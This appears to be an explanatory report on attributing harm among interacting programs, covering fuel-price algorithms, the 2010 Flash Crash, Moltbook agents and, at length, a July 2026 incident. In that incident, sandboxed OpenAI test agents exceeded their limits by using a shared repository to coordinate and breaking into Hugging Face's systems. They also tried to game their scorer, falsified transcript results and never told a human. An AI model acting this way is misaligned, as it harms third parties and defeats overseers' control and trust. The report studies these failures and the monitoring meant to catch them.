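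The estimated effect also varied between versions of the study. In a 2020 draft, Assad and colleagues estimated that margins rose 28% in two-station markets. Clark and Ershov (2023), in an article with the same title as the study, gave almost 40% for markets with two or three stations, after a change in the measures used to identify adopters. A notice from MSI (2024) for a talk by Ershov gave 30%. The pattern held in the version that Assad and colleagues published in 2024, with margins again rising only where every station had adopted.

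Margins took time to rise. In the 2021 draft, they were 0.6 cents higher in the first six months after both stations adopted the software, 1.2 cents higher in the next six, and 3.9 cents higher after a year. Only the last figure is statistically significant at the 5% level. The delay fits the simulated pricing games of Calvano and colleagues, in which programs would have needed at least a year to learn to collude if each round had lasted a few minutes. But cartels run by people have also taken years to raise prices, so the delay alone doesn't show that the software was learning.

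Where both stations had adopted pricing programs, the chance that a station would match its rival's price cut within five minutes rose by about 18 percentage points, but the chance that it would follow an increase did not rise. The station that usually charged more also stopped undercutting the other, whereas in postcodes without adopters it did so on about one day in ten. Adopters were identified partly by how quickly they responded, so faster matching is partly built into the result. The difference between cuts and increases is not built in, and it is what one would expect if the programs had learned that a price cut wins customers for only a few minutes.

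### An effect that belongs to two sellers

Adoption by two German stations resembles the earlier example of a server that shuts down only if it receives both commands. Adoption by one station adds roughly nothing, while adoption by both adds 3.2 cents. The but-for effect of each station's adoption is therefore the full 3.2 cents, and its Shapley share is 1.6 cents. Because these figures are the same for both stations, they can't be used to identify one as the cause. The average gap between the two stations' prices also did not change, which suggests that both raised their prices by similar amounts. All these figures are averages over many postcodes, so they can't establish that adoption raised prices in any particular town.

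Assad and colleagues also had no customer list to check their adopters against. A German trade magazine had named a2i Systems as a supplier, but the company told the researchers it had never been active in Germany. If many of the sudden changes had another cause, such as a new pricing policy at a brand's headquarters, the study would attribute the policy's effect to software. Predicting adoption from the brand's other stations wouldn't remove this error, because the policy would affect them too.

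Even if the software did raise margins, it may not have done so by learning to collude. Brown and MacKay (2023), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, show in a model that simple pricing programs can raise prices without collusion. If one seller's program always responds at once to a slower rival, the rival has little to gain from cutting its price. If this explained the higher margins, a station without the software should earn more once its rival adopts it, but Assad and colleagues found no such change. Programs could also charge too much because they haven't yet learned to compete, but then margins should start high and fall, whereas in Germany they rose.

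A shared software supplier is harder to rule out. If both stations used the same one, a single program might set both prices using data from each station, and they would be coordinating through the supplier. Plaintiffs in more than 20 US lawsuits in 2022 and 2023 made this kind of claim about RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. Clark and Ershov suggest that competition authorities take a census of pricing software to find out whether rivals use the same program. Tacit collusion fits the German data better than most alternatives, but Assad and colleagues say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by any of the firms.

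### The crash of 6 May 2010

Investigators of the 2010 "Flash Crash" had much better records but still assigned blame differently. On the afternoon of 6 May, the Dow Jones index of US shares fell by more than 600 points within 15 minutes, then quickly recovered most of the loss.

In September 2010, staff at the CFTC and the SEC, the US regulators responsible for futures and shares, published *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. Their account, as FOW reported in *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, starts at 2:32 pm, when a fund manager's program began executing an order to sell 75,000 E-mini futures contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The regulators did not name the seller, but officials confirmed to the Los Angeles Times (2010) that it was the investment firm Waddell & Reed.

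The program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell very rapidly, were among the first buyers. They built up about 3,300 contracts and then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44.

Under the 9% rule, the fund's program based its sales on trading volume, which included trades that other programs made in response to those sales. If 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute, the fund's program sells 900 in the next. If high-frequency traders then pass contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, it sells 1,800, even though nobody new wants to hold the contracts.

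In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) examined the high-frequency traders' part in more detail, using records of individual E-mini trades from that day and the three days before. The emphasis of their conclusion changed between versions. In an early version, they wrote that these traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. In a 2014 version, they wrote that the traders contributed by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. In the accepted version, they emphasised that the most active of these traders did not change their trading pattern as prices fell.

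All three statements can be true. Traders who follow the same pattern every day may do little harm on a calm day but deepen a fall when a very large order arrives. Comparing their actions with their usual behaviour would miss this effect, even though the market might have fallen much less if they had stopped selling. COMA's baseline has the same problem with habitual actions.

In 2015, US authorities charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, and alleged that he had contributed to the flash crash of May 2010. He had used a program to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, a practice called spoofing, which misled other traders about how much was for sale. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing in 2016. The plea established that he had broken the law, but not how far prices would have fallen without him. He had also used similar methods on many other days when no crash followed.

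The accounts differ partly because they address different questions. The regulators investigated what set off the fall, while Kirilenko and colleagues studied how one class of trader behaved during it. The prosecutors had to show that a particular person had broken the law. Removing any one of the large sale, the rapid reselling and the false orders might have reduced the fall, so their effects could overlap and needn't add up to 600 points. Nobody can measure them separately without knowing how all the other programs would have responded.

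### Halting a market before anyone knows the cause

The futures market stopped falling before anyone had explained the drop. At about 2:45 pm, a safeguard at the Chicago exchange paused E-mini trading for five seconds because the next trades could have moved the price too far. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to recover. Regulators published their final report almost five months later, and the charges against Sarao came almost five years after the drop.

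A halt like this doesn't depend on attribution because it stops every program at once, including those not at fault. It also interrupts the feedback between programs. During the halt, a program that follows volume has no new volume to follow, and slower traders have time to decide that the price is too low and place buy orders.

A halt covers only the market that its operator controls. Many individual shares kept falling after the futures had begun to recover, and the exchanges later cancelled thousands of trades made at extreme prices. US regulators then introduced trading pauses for individual shares. A halt also prevents investigators from observing how far the price would have fallen without it.

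Halts work best when harm appears as a sudden movement in something the operator already measures. The German margins rose by a few cents over more than a year, so a limit on sudden price changes would not have caught them. An authority could cap prices or margins instead, but it would have to decide what a competitive price was, and the cap would affect stations whose costs had risen for ordinary reasons.

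### Who directs the posts on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, attracted wide attention in early 2026. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) reports that it had 2.45 million registered agents and about 12 million comments by that February. Agents debated consciousness and formed communities, but nobody could tell from the posts alone whether people had told them to.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (2026) uses timing to help separate posts that agents make on their own from posts that people prompt. The agents' software has a "heartbeat" that wakes each agent at regular intervals to check the site. A person can tell an agent to post at any moment, which breaks the rhythm. One measure of regularity is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their average. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of 1, 7, 2 and 6 hours averages the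 same but scores about 0.64. The study combines timing with other signals because people can influence agents in several ways.

Timing can make an autonomous agent look human-prompted, or a human-directed agent look autonomous. An agent that wakes on schedule will look irregular if it posts only when it has something to add, or if its computer is sometimes switched off. An agent will look autonomous if its owner writes detailed instructions once and then leaves it to run. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes files in which owners set an agent's beliefs, personality and posting rules, and compares the result to a "programmable persona". Regular timing may therefore show that nobody prompted a particular post, but not that the agent chose the subject or opinion.

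Studies disagree about how autonomous Moltbook agents are, partly because they count different kinds of human involvement. *When AI Agents Teach Each Other* estimates that people partly steered 15–20% of active posters and calls the rest fully autonomous, while *When Agents Talk* says that the agents are not fully autonomous. The first study counts signs of continuing human involvement, and the second also counts the instructions an agent started with. The 15–20% estimate relies on posting patterns and on what owners disclosed in profiles, so it could miss people who hid their involvement. It also excludes automated spam about minting digital tokens, which made up 58% of the posts collected.

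Some accounts may not belong to agents. *When Agents Talk* found that people had bypassed the site's checks to run spam campaigns and to plant instructions for agents that read the posts. In *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026), the busiest account published 6,384 posts in 15 days, or one about every three and a half minutes. That pace suggests automation, but the researchers did not verify that every account was non-human. They also had no comparable data from a human forum, which they consider the study's most important gap, because patterns that look peculiar to agents might also appear when people discuss AI online.

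Asking agents who directed them doesn't settle the question, because they can be unreliable about what influenced them, as the Check Point test showed. In *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (2026), a study of how people keep their agents' posts novel, agents answered questions about their own posting. One described itself as its user's agent, "not an independent voice". Another said most of what it drafted never appeared on the site. If that is accurate, the public posts are a selected sample of what the agents write.

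Researchers can avoid some of this uncertainty by putting their own agents on the site. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) does this with agents that differ in personality, model and guardrails. One set of instructions tells an agent that it has full autonomy and should not wait for human input. That agent acts independently because a person told it to, and its owner may have to answer for what it does. If two agents differ only in their instructions, researchers can attribute a consistent difference in behaviour to those instructions, although they still can't control which other accounts each agent meets.

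### What the records leave out

The three cases differ in how much an outsider can learn from the available records.

| Case | What the record contains | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| German petrol stations | Each price change, with the station and the minute | The software each station used and its instructions |
| 2010 crash | Individual E-mini trades, sorted by type of trader | What the other traders would have done if one had acted differently |
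| Moltbook | Public posts and comments, with account names and times | Owners' instructions and prompts, and posts that never appeared |

The field data show effects on people outside the experiments. In the 2021 German draft, average prices rose by 4 cents a litre, or 2 euros for a 50-litre tank, where both stations adopted the software. Drivers paid this even though managers could override the software. The crash involved far more traders than any of the agent experiments had participants.

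The researchers in the German study could compare stations only because some had adopted the software and others had not, and they had to infer which had adopted it. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities test pricing programs in simulated markets before firms use them, to see whether a program punishes a rival's price cut. Such a test would give investigators a controlled comparison and a record of the program's behaviour. It would be less reliable for a program that keeps learning after release, because the program could later adopt a strategy it did not use in the test.

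## The July 2026 incident in which isolated OpenAI agents acted together

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in separate sandboxes contacted one another and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Greenblatt investigated the agents' behaviour with Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI published a technical report about its systems and response. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) dates from 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it.

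### What was supposed to keep the agents apart

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit a known software flaw. To pass, an agent had to use the specified flaw to obtain a "flag", a piece of data that proves it got in. Each run had its own container, a closed-off computing environment with no direct connection to the internet. Agents still needed to install software, so OpenAI let them fetch it from an internal repository that held copies of public packages.

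This arrangement separated the agents' computers, but the agents all used the same repository, which was not designed to keep users' activity apart. An agent could see that others were installing packages. It could also leave text for them to find, using only the access it needed to install software. The repository was therefore a channel of the kind Lampson described. OpenAI lists three risks that its network controls were meant to address: uncontrolled outbound traffic, prohibited destinations, and too little visibility into what a model did on the network. The list doesn't include communication between agents.

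Agents had been using this channel since May. On 12 May, an agent in training that couldn't reach a protein database file left a note in the repository asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes the next day and began writing their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they didn't have to break into anything. By 26 May, agents had used information from the notes to help them reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this activity around that time.

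On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator access to the repository. A monitoring alert the next day led OpenAI's responders to the run and its message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' traffic brought the repository down on 4 July. OpenAI removed the shared login, blocked the routes it knew about and switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages.

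OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July. Within a day of the first new runs, agents were again exchanging messages through the repository, using a different method. The repairs had closed particular routes, but the agents still shared a service they could all write to. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know that the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

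### From a request for help to an attack

The main message board started late on 8 July, when an agent asked for help with a task that was impossible because the flaw it had to use could not reveal the flag. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched had sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The test included impossible tasks by mistake. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of the tasks can't be solved as intended, and OpenAI found 198, or 22%, that no model had ever solved. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

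Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They could have passed by submitting it, but they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running any such check. Much of the group's later work was an attempt to defeat this imagined check, and this was also the main reason the group attacked Hugging Face. No agent could discover the mistake by submitting a flag, because submitting ended its run.

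The agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other test runs that would show how the scorer worked. The table lists the main events with Greenblatt's partly reconstructed times, in Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, about 23:00 | An agent sets up the main message board |
| 10 July, about 09:40 | Another agent finds working Hugging Face logins and posts them |
| 11 July, about 04:40 | The agent that found the logins gains the ability to read files on a Hugging Face server |
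| 11 July, about 16:00 | A different agent runs commands on Hugging Face's servers |
| 12 July, about 01:30 | Many of the agents on the board stop at the same moment |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain |

Once the agents confirmed that they could read files on the server, the share of the board's active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to more than 90%. About 700 agents took part in all. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

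The damage to customers appears to have been limited. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) lists five datasets as the customer content accessed. Their names and files suggested a connection to security tests of this kind. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the company's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". He referred to a single agent, but an attack by hundreds of agents could look like the work of one to the victim.

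### Coordinators, assignments and volunteers

The agents organised the group themselves. About ten hours after the board opened, the agent that had started it met another instance with the same task and a much larger compute budget. It gave its notes to that instance, which called itself PHASEONE[big] (the investigators replaced part of the name) and became the main organiser. PHASEONE[big] wrote in its reasoning that it should build a way to delegate rather than "own everything".

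PHASEONE[big] sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Agents that accepted an assignment often passed parts of it on. Of 30 agents that Greenblatt and the METR investigators sampled at random, nine had received work traceable to PHASEONE[big]. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and assigned members to separate "lanes". The structure resembled an orchestrator with sub-agents, but the orchestrators had taken on that role themselves.

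The agents also developed rules for sharing resources. One agent could own a file, and others could ask for a hold or a veto before someone changed it. In one case, the owner of a shared file stopped responding and the file disappeared. A teammate with a copy announced a countdown, waited for objections, and restored the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. The rules could also be a formality. Another agent gave its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky step and went ahead when none replied.

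Some experiments could cause the agent running them to fail its own task. For example, the group wanted to know whether a damaged test target would be replaced with an easier version. An agent that damaged its target would almost certainly fail if no easier version replaced it. PHASEONE[big] had long-running agents recruit others that had nearly used up their budgets. One reluctant agent tried to delay for two hours. A recruiter told it that it had already lost its chance of passing and that the result could save hundreds of others. Another volunteer promised to report on an experiment with its own container, and its transcript ends right after the attempt.

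Agents often described such choices as altruistic, but many of the volunteers risked little because they had already seen the calculated flag and thought the scorer would disqualify them for it. The agent that first proposed one series of experiments withdrew its contribution minutes before submitting because it judged the risk to its score too high. The evidence is consistent with agents giving some weight to the group's success, but more to their own when they still expected to pass.

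### How the episode ended, and what had been switched off

The attack had mostly subsided before OpenAI knew about it. All eleven agents that the investigators identified as its main coordinators had stopped by early 12 July. Greenblatt and the METR researchers think an outside process probably ended so many runs at once, but they don't know what it was. When Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, at least one remaining agent assumed this was a temporary fault and decided to wait.

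OpenAI made the connection a week later. It began investigating on 19 July after an alert about its own infrastructure, and the next day its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the attack. OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs, and on 25 July it ended all training and use of the research model that had driven most of the activity.

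The activity on 19 July also showed that stopping a group's members may not be enough, because material they leave behind can still help later agents. In one run that day, agents on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the repository and used it to regain administrator access.

OpenAI had switched off several safeguards to measure the most its models could do. The agents ran without the classifiers that block dangerous cybersecurity work in commercial products, without the standard instructions to stay within bounds, and without the automatic reviewer, a second model that checks risky actions before an agent takes them. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and never meant to release. The rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol, with its safeguards reduced.

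After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model would compromise outside infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, using the commercial software and instructions reduced the rate to less than 1% of its previous level. The reviewer would also have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. These results suggest that the missing safeguards mattered a great deal. But OpenAI's description of the first test doesn't mention a message board, and agents might respond differently when peers offer them working logins and a plan. If a hundredfold reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, which might still have been enough to carry out the attack.

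### Whether the number of agents mattered

Greenblatt and the METR researchers judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. In their best example, the group learned part of the command that started the scorer by having one agent submit and arrange for information about the scorer to reach the others. A single agent can't observe what happens after it submits, because its run is over. An agent that could submit repeatedly and keep its notes might learn the same thing alone, so the group's advantage depended on the one-submission rule as well as on the number of agents.

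Sharing also let agents combine discoveries. Suppose an attack needs three discoveries, and each agent has a 1 in 100 chance of making any one of them. An isolated agent has a one in a million chance of making all three, so the chance that any of 700 isolated agents succeeds is about 0.07%. If the 700 share what they find, only one of them has to make each discovery, and the chance that they find all three is about 99.7%.

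The calculation assumes that the discoveries are independent and equally hard for every agent. This may not hold, because the same agent found the Hugging Face logins and the way to read files. OpenAI also attributes the main chain of the compromise to "an instance" of the research model, so one capable agent may have done much of the work. However, the agent that found the logins had looked for them because others on the board wanted them, and Greenblatt and the METR researchers credit a different agent with running the first commands.

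Coordination also caused problems. Agents duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and spread confident but wrong predictions about when their containers would restart. By 13 July, they still had no general way to fool the scorer. The investigators therefore say it is hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them. To find out, researchers would have to compare these agents with the same number of agents on the same budgets but without a shared service. That comparison would be difficult to run because OpenAI has cut off access to the research model, even for its own researchers.

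### Why the agents cooperated

OpenAI trains its leading models to use a collaboration tool that lets a model start sub-agents and divide a task among them. OpenAI believes that models carried this habit over to improvised channels, where working together was also useful, and that training then sometimes rewarded them for it. The research model had trained while the earlier message board was available. In one of its training runs, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as passing on data that agents weren't meant to share, rose sharply.

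William Anderson, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, puts OpenAI's view more strongly, saying the company believes that training agents to serve as sub-agents played an important part in making them defer to others. OpenAI's report more directly supports the idea that they had learned to collaborate. An agent that defers will follow an assignment that doesn't help it, while one that has learned to collaborate may join only when it expects to benefit. A researcher also suggested to the METR and Redwood investigators that collaborative training might explain why agents treated requests on the board as instructions, but the investigators did not have the remit to examine this.

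The agents' stated reasons suggest a shared goal more than deference. Greenblatt and colleagues had an AI system classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons for each. It found that 97 cited an interest in the scorer, 89 an interest in task solutions or records of other runs, 25 a direct assignment or division of labour, and 21 helping peers. The investigators had no time to check the classifications closely. The last two figures could also be too low, because the Check Point test found that agents may leave their peers out when they explain themselves.

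Peers could also make a forbidden action seem acceptable. Agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, but one continued on the grounds that the task was impossible and "peers doing it". When one agent refused to take part, the others carried on without it. Agents did sometimes restrain each other. One that had gained access to an email account asked the board whether it could write to a dataset's owner. Another agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the first complied.

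No agent told a human. A search of about 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered doing so. One noted that it had no user to notify, and others either said reporting wasn't their task or turned to the message board as the authority.

Most of the conditions that Drexler said make collusion easier were present. The agents were mostly copies of one model, had similar goals, could see one another's messages and acted many times. They could also succeed without the few that refused. Their similarity probably helped them communicate, since newcomers often understood messages too compressed to mean much to an outsider.

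### Four lessons, and how far they reach

Anderson draws four lessons from this and other recent incidents. He wrote before he could use the METR and Redwood findings, which support some of his points better than others.

His first lesson is that safety often doesn't carry over from individual agents to a group. He thinks the group made its members' failures worse, because agents took their peers' behaviour as a reason to continue and gained abilities from what others shared. He also notes that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the agents on it may have been unusually easy to persuade. Researchers can't separate the group's influence from this selection in the incident, but they can in the consultancy experiments of Shen and colleagues, who decided which agents worked in groups.

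Anderson also warns about misbehaviour that appears only in certain situations. If thousands of instances share an environment, whatever causes one to misbehave may affect many at once, even if none pursues a harmful goal in every situation. The rush to join the attack fits this description well. He recommends that monitors run on different models from the agents they watch, preferably from different families, so that they are less likely to fail together.

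His claim that rogue groups will tend towards more ambitious goals has less support. He argues that agents with ambitious goals need more help, so they have more reason to recruit others, and that groups with persistent goals are more likely to survive attempts to remove them. He acknowledges that this group kept to the modest aim of passing a test. Its methods expanded from asking for a file to seeking control of other companies' systems, but they served the same aim. He cites the board's return after OpenAI erased it as an example of selection. A simpler explanation is that the new agents faced the same impossible tasks and ran on a model that had already learned to use such boards.

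The fourth lesson is that training against one group failure can produce another. Agents may learn to collude when trained to cooperate, or to treat others ruthlessly when trained to resist exploitation. In a simulated business competition, Anthropic's Claude lied to competitors and formed cartels, which Anthropic attributed partly to training against hostile agents. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic omitted that training and some business-specific training from Opus 4.8. This is better evidence of a trade-off than the July incident, where nobody varied the training.

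Cotra's interpretation, which she presented with Greenblatt and Wijk, relies more on the circumstances of the test. An impossible task pushed agents to search widely for ways to cheat. Because the tasks involved flaws in existing software, agents often thought of downloading other versions, which led them to the repository and the board. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents at once and given some of them budgets lasting days, so they had time for large projects. The investigators did not examine whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse harm elsewhere, or how training had produced it.

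OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario", caused by an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. The agents had been assigned to break into software, the usual safeguards were off, and nearly all the agents ran on one experimental model. The incident is therefore a poor basis for estimating how likely agents are to attack anyone when they do ordinary work, such as processing invoices, under normal safeguards.

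The conditions that led to the incident may be less unusual than the incident itself. OpenAI's report says that the scale of training makes it hard to ensure that every task can be solved as intended, and companies want persistent agents because long tasks require them. Anderson cites a report from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, saying that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across test runs. Those were also cybersecurity tests, but the agents that left the first notes in OpenAI's repository in May were looking for a missing file, not doing security work.

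## How investigators traced actions to agents in recent incidents

Investigators had to work out which company was running the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 before they could identify the agents themselves. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both found the same stolen logins, which helped link the attack to OpenAI. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face had also found the network name of OpenAI's package repository and the outside account where the agents stored files. The two companies had collected this evidence separately, so the link doesn't depend on either one's records alone.

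It took longer to find out which of tens of thousands of agents did what. Greenblatt, Wijk and Cotra spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of model time that OpenAI provided free.

### From stored entries to individual agents

The investigators started with a copy of the part of the repository that served as the main message board. It held about 20 million files and directories, of which about 1.2 million had names starting with a prefix the agents used for messages. With help from an OpenAI researcher, the investigators checked the other 18.8 million and concluded that they were not deliberate communication, although most came from attempts to cheat.

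Most of the 1.2 million entries were fragments of files that agents had split up to share. The investigators sorted the entries by patterns in their names, put the fragments back in order and tried to open the reassembled files. This reduced more than a million entries to about 6,000 files, about three quarters of which opened. The investigators also identified about 63,000 ordinary messages and estimated that the unsorted entries contained a few thousand more.

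The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' reasoning. OpenAI found most of these by searching that week's ExploitGym runs for the board's address. By the end, the investigators could match almost any message to the agent that wrote it, and often to agents that read it.

Investigators needed the transcripts because any agent could post under any name. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action. Agents then began to sign messages cryptographically, and by the end of that day 19 of them had signed 429 messages. Signatures can show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that the holder was the first to use the name. At least one agent also accepted a signature without checking it. The transcripts showed that each name usually belonged to one agent.

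The transcripts gave rough start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had seen the real time, for example by asking its computer for the date, and assumed the steps between those moments were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 10:00 and then, 30 steps later, 10:30, the method puts the tenth step at 10:10. But if the fifth step was a 20-minute wait, the tenth happened at about 10:23.

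To test the method, they hid known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 such tests, the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes. But known times tend to cluster, so most tests were easy, and the worst error was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to put the main stages of the attack in order, but not always to tell which of two agents acted first. For example, three agents seemed to have falsified records before the agent whose method spread through the group did, and Greenblatt and the METR researchers say inaccurate times might explain this.

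### What the records missed

To estimate how many agents were missing from their set, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the author of each. It found the exact action behind 93 messages and a likely author for about six more. The investigators concluded that the agents in their set accounted for well over 95% of the board's activity. "Well over" is slightly too strong, since a sample of 100 could also contain only one miss if the true figure were just under 95%. Still, few of the board's active agents can be missing.

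This check covers only the main board. OpenAI had selected most of the transcripts by searching for that board, and the 100 messages came from it too, so an agent that took part only through another channel would be missing from both. Agents also used other channels, including an earlier board elsewhere in the repository, external file-sharing services and Hugging Face datasets. OpenAI estimates that the main board held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication that passed through the repository. The investigators thought this plausible but didn't check it carefully, and their own scans suggested that little communication went through external services.

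An agent's transcript may also be missing some of its actions. When a container reset, the record of recent steps disappeared along with the agent's own memory of them, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent noticed messages that it had written but couldn't remember sending. Other transcripts end too early. One agent's script was still posting about three and a half hours after the agent's last recorded step. Allowing for these gaps, the investigators think they have a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

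At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contain results that agents had falsified. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print a particular word, but the recorded result is a different word, because the command never ran. All the examples found were small, obvious tests. The agents wanted to fool an imagined scorer and rarely reasoned about deceiving people. The investigators argue that if agents had falsified records on a large scale, some cases of medium severity would probably have turned up. This argument is reasonable, but the AI search that found the 96 transcripts missed other cases, including one by the agent that started the board.

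OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Yet the transcripts it gave the investigators contain the false results. Both can be true if the graders and monitors use logs other than these transcripts, but OpenAI doesn't explain the discrepancy. To verify a particular command, an investigator would have to compare the transcript with a record the agent couldn't reach, such as the victim's logs.

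Agents could also have altered the board. OpenAI copied it on 20 July, a day after agents regained administrator access to the repository. The investigators found no successful deletions, but they had no transcripts from 19 July.

### Relying on AI analysts

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. Even at 2 million tokens, or roughly 1.5 million words, one transcript would take a person about 100 hours to read. Reading 1,300 of them would take about 65 working years. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced more than a thousand pages of analysis.

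The investigators checked as much of the analyst agents' work as they could and found mistakes. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. In one incident, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The first analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the board had approved the change.

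GPT-5.6 Sol was also the model behind a small share of the attackers. The investigators saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading the transcripts might encourage it to side with the agents.

When an analyst matches a message to the action that wrote it, a person can check the text. It is harder to check whether an agent joined the attack, or why. The estimate that about 700 agents took part comes from GPT-5.6 Sol's classification of the transcripts, so it is less certain than the identity of the agent that wrote a particular message. A model from another developer could repeat the classification as a check, although different models sometimes make the same mistakes.

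### How the account changed

The investigators revised their account substantially as OpenAI gave them more material.

| Visit | Transcripts | What the investigators could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 200 more | Little with confidence, because the full copy of the board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The main kinds of message and how agents reasoned about ethics, but not how sophisticated the coordination was |
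| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Who organised the main projects, and that agents had falsified some records |

OpenAI had chosen the first 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the investigators sampled 100 messages from the board. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the investigators could find the author for only three of those. OpenAI later found the author for six of the 15, and after a larger test it estimated that the first set contained about 30% of the relevant activity. It then provided the larger set, using a simple search similar to one the investigators had proposed.

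Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" referred to a stage of a project. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to PHASEONE[big], the main organiser. With the smaller set, they could easily have described a project with phases and missed the agent running it.

The investigators still depended on OpenAI for the evidence. They couldn't search its systems themselves, and they had to accept its assurance that the transcripts were unredacted. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise.

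### What made the agents act

The transcripts show fairly clearly which agent found the Hugging Face logins and which first ran commands there. They sometimes also show that one agent influenced another. On 9 July, one agent created a mailbox on the board, but no one wrote to it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently. Later, an agent looked at a mailbox, wrote in its reasoning that it would follow the new convention, and created its own. The record supports a claim of influence in this last case because the agent read a particular message and gave it as the reason for its next action.

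Agents can be wrong about their own influence. The agent that started the main board thought many others had discovered messaging at the same time, but it had given them the idea.

It is much harder to tell whether the group made agents behave worse or attracted agents that were already breaking rules. Suppose 100 of 1,000 agents are looking for ways to cheat, and only those 100 find a message board. Of those 100, 90 attack another company, while none of the other 900 do. If 80 of the 100 would have attacked without the board, it raised their attack rate by only 10 percentage points, but comparing them with the other 900 would suggest that it raised the rate from 0 to 90%.

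There is good evidence that the July board attracted agents that were already in trouble, since almost all the tasks they discussed there were ones no model had solved. OpenAI also found that agents allowed to reason for longer were more likely to join the board. This could be because they had more time to get stuck and try forbidden methods, or just more time to come across the board.

The best evidence of influence concerns 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began. More than 90% of them quickly joined in. The board's tendency to attract rule-breakers can't explain that change, because these agents were already there. They learned from the board that an attack was working, and most probably wouldn't have discovered this alone. The group therefore very likely caused many of them to join this particular attack.

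This doesn't show that the group made the agents more willing to break rules. One agent might have already been willing to attack Hugging Face and needed only to learn a way in, while another might have held back until it saw its peers taking part. OpenAI states that messages from peers caused models to deviate from their goal, but testing that claim requires comparing the same kind of agents with and without those messages.

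Three sets of re-runs could help settle the question, using simulated targets in place of real companies.

| Re-run | What it would test |
|---|---|
| Repeat the same tasks and budgets, with and without a shared place to write | How much access to the group changes the number of attacks |
| Give agents solvable tasks and show the board to a random half | Whether the group influences agents that have little reason to cheat |
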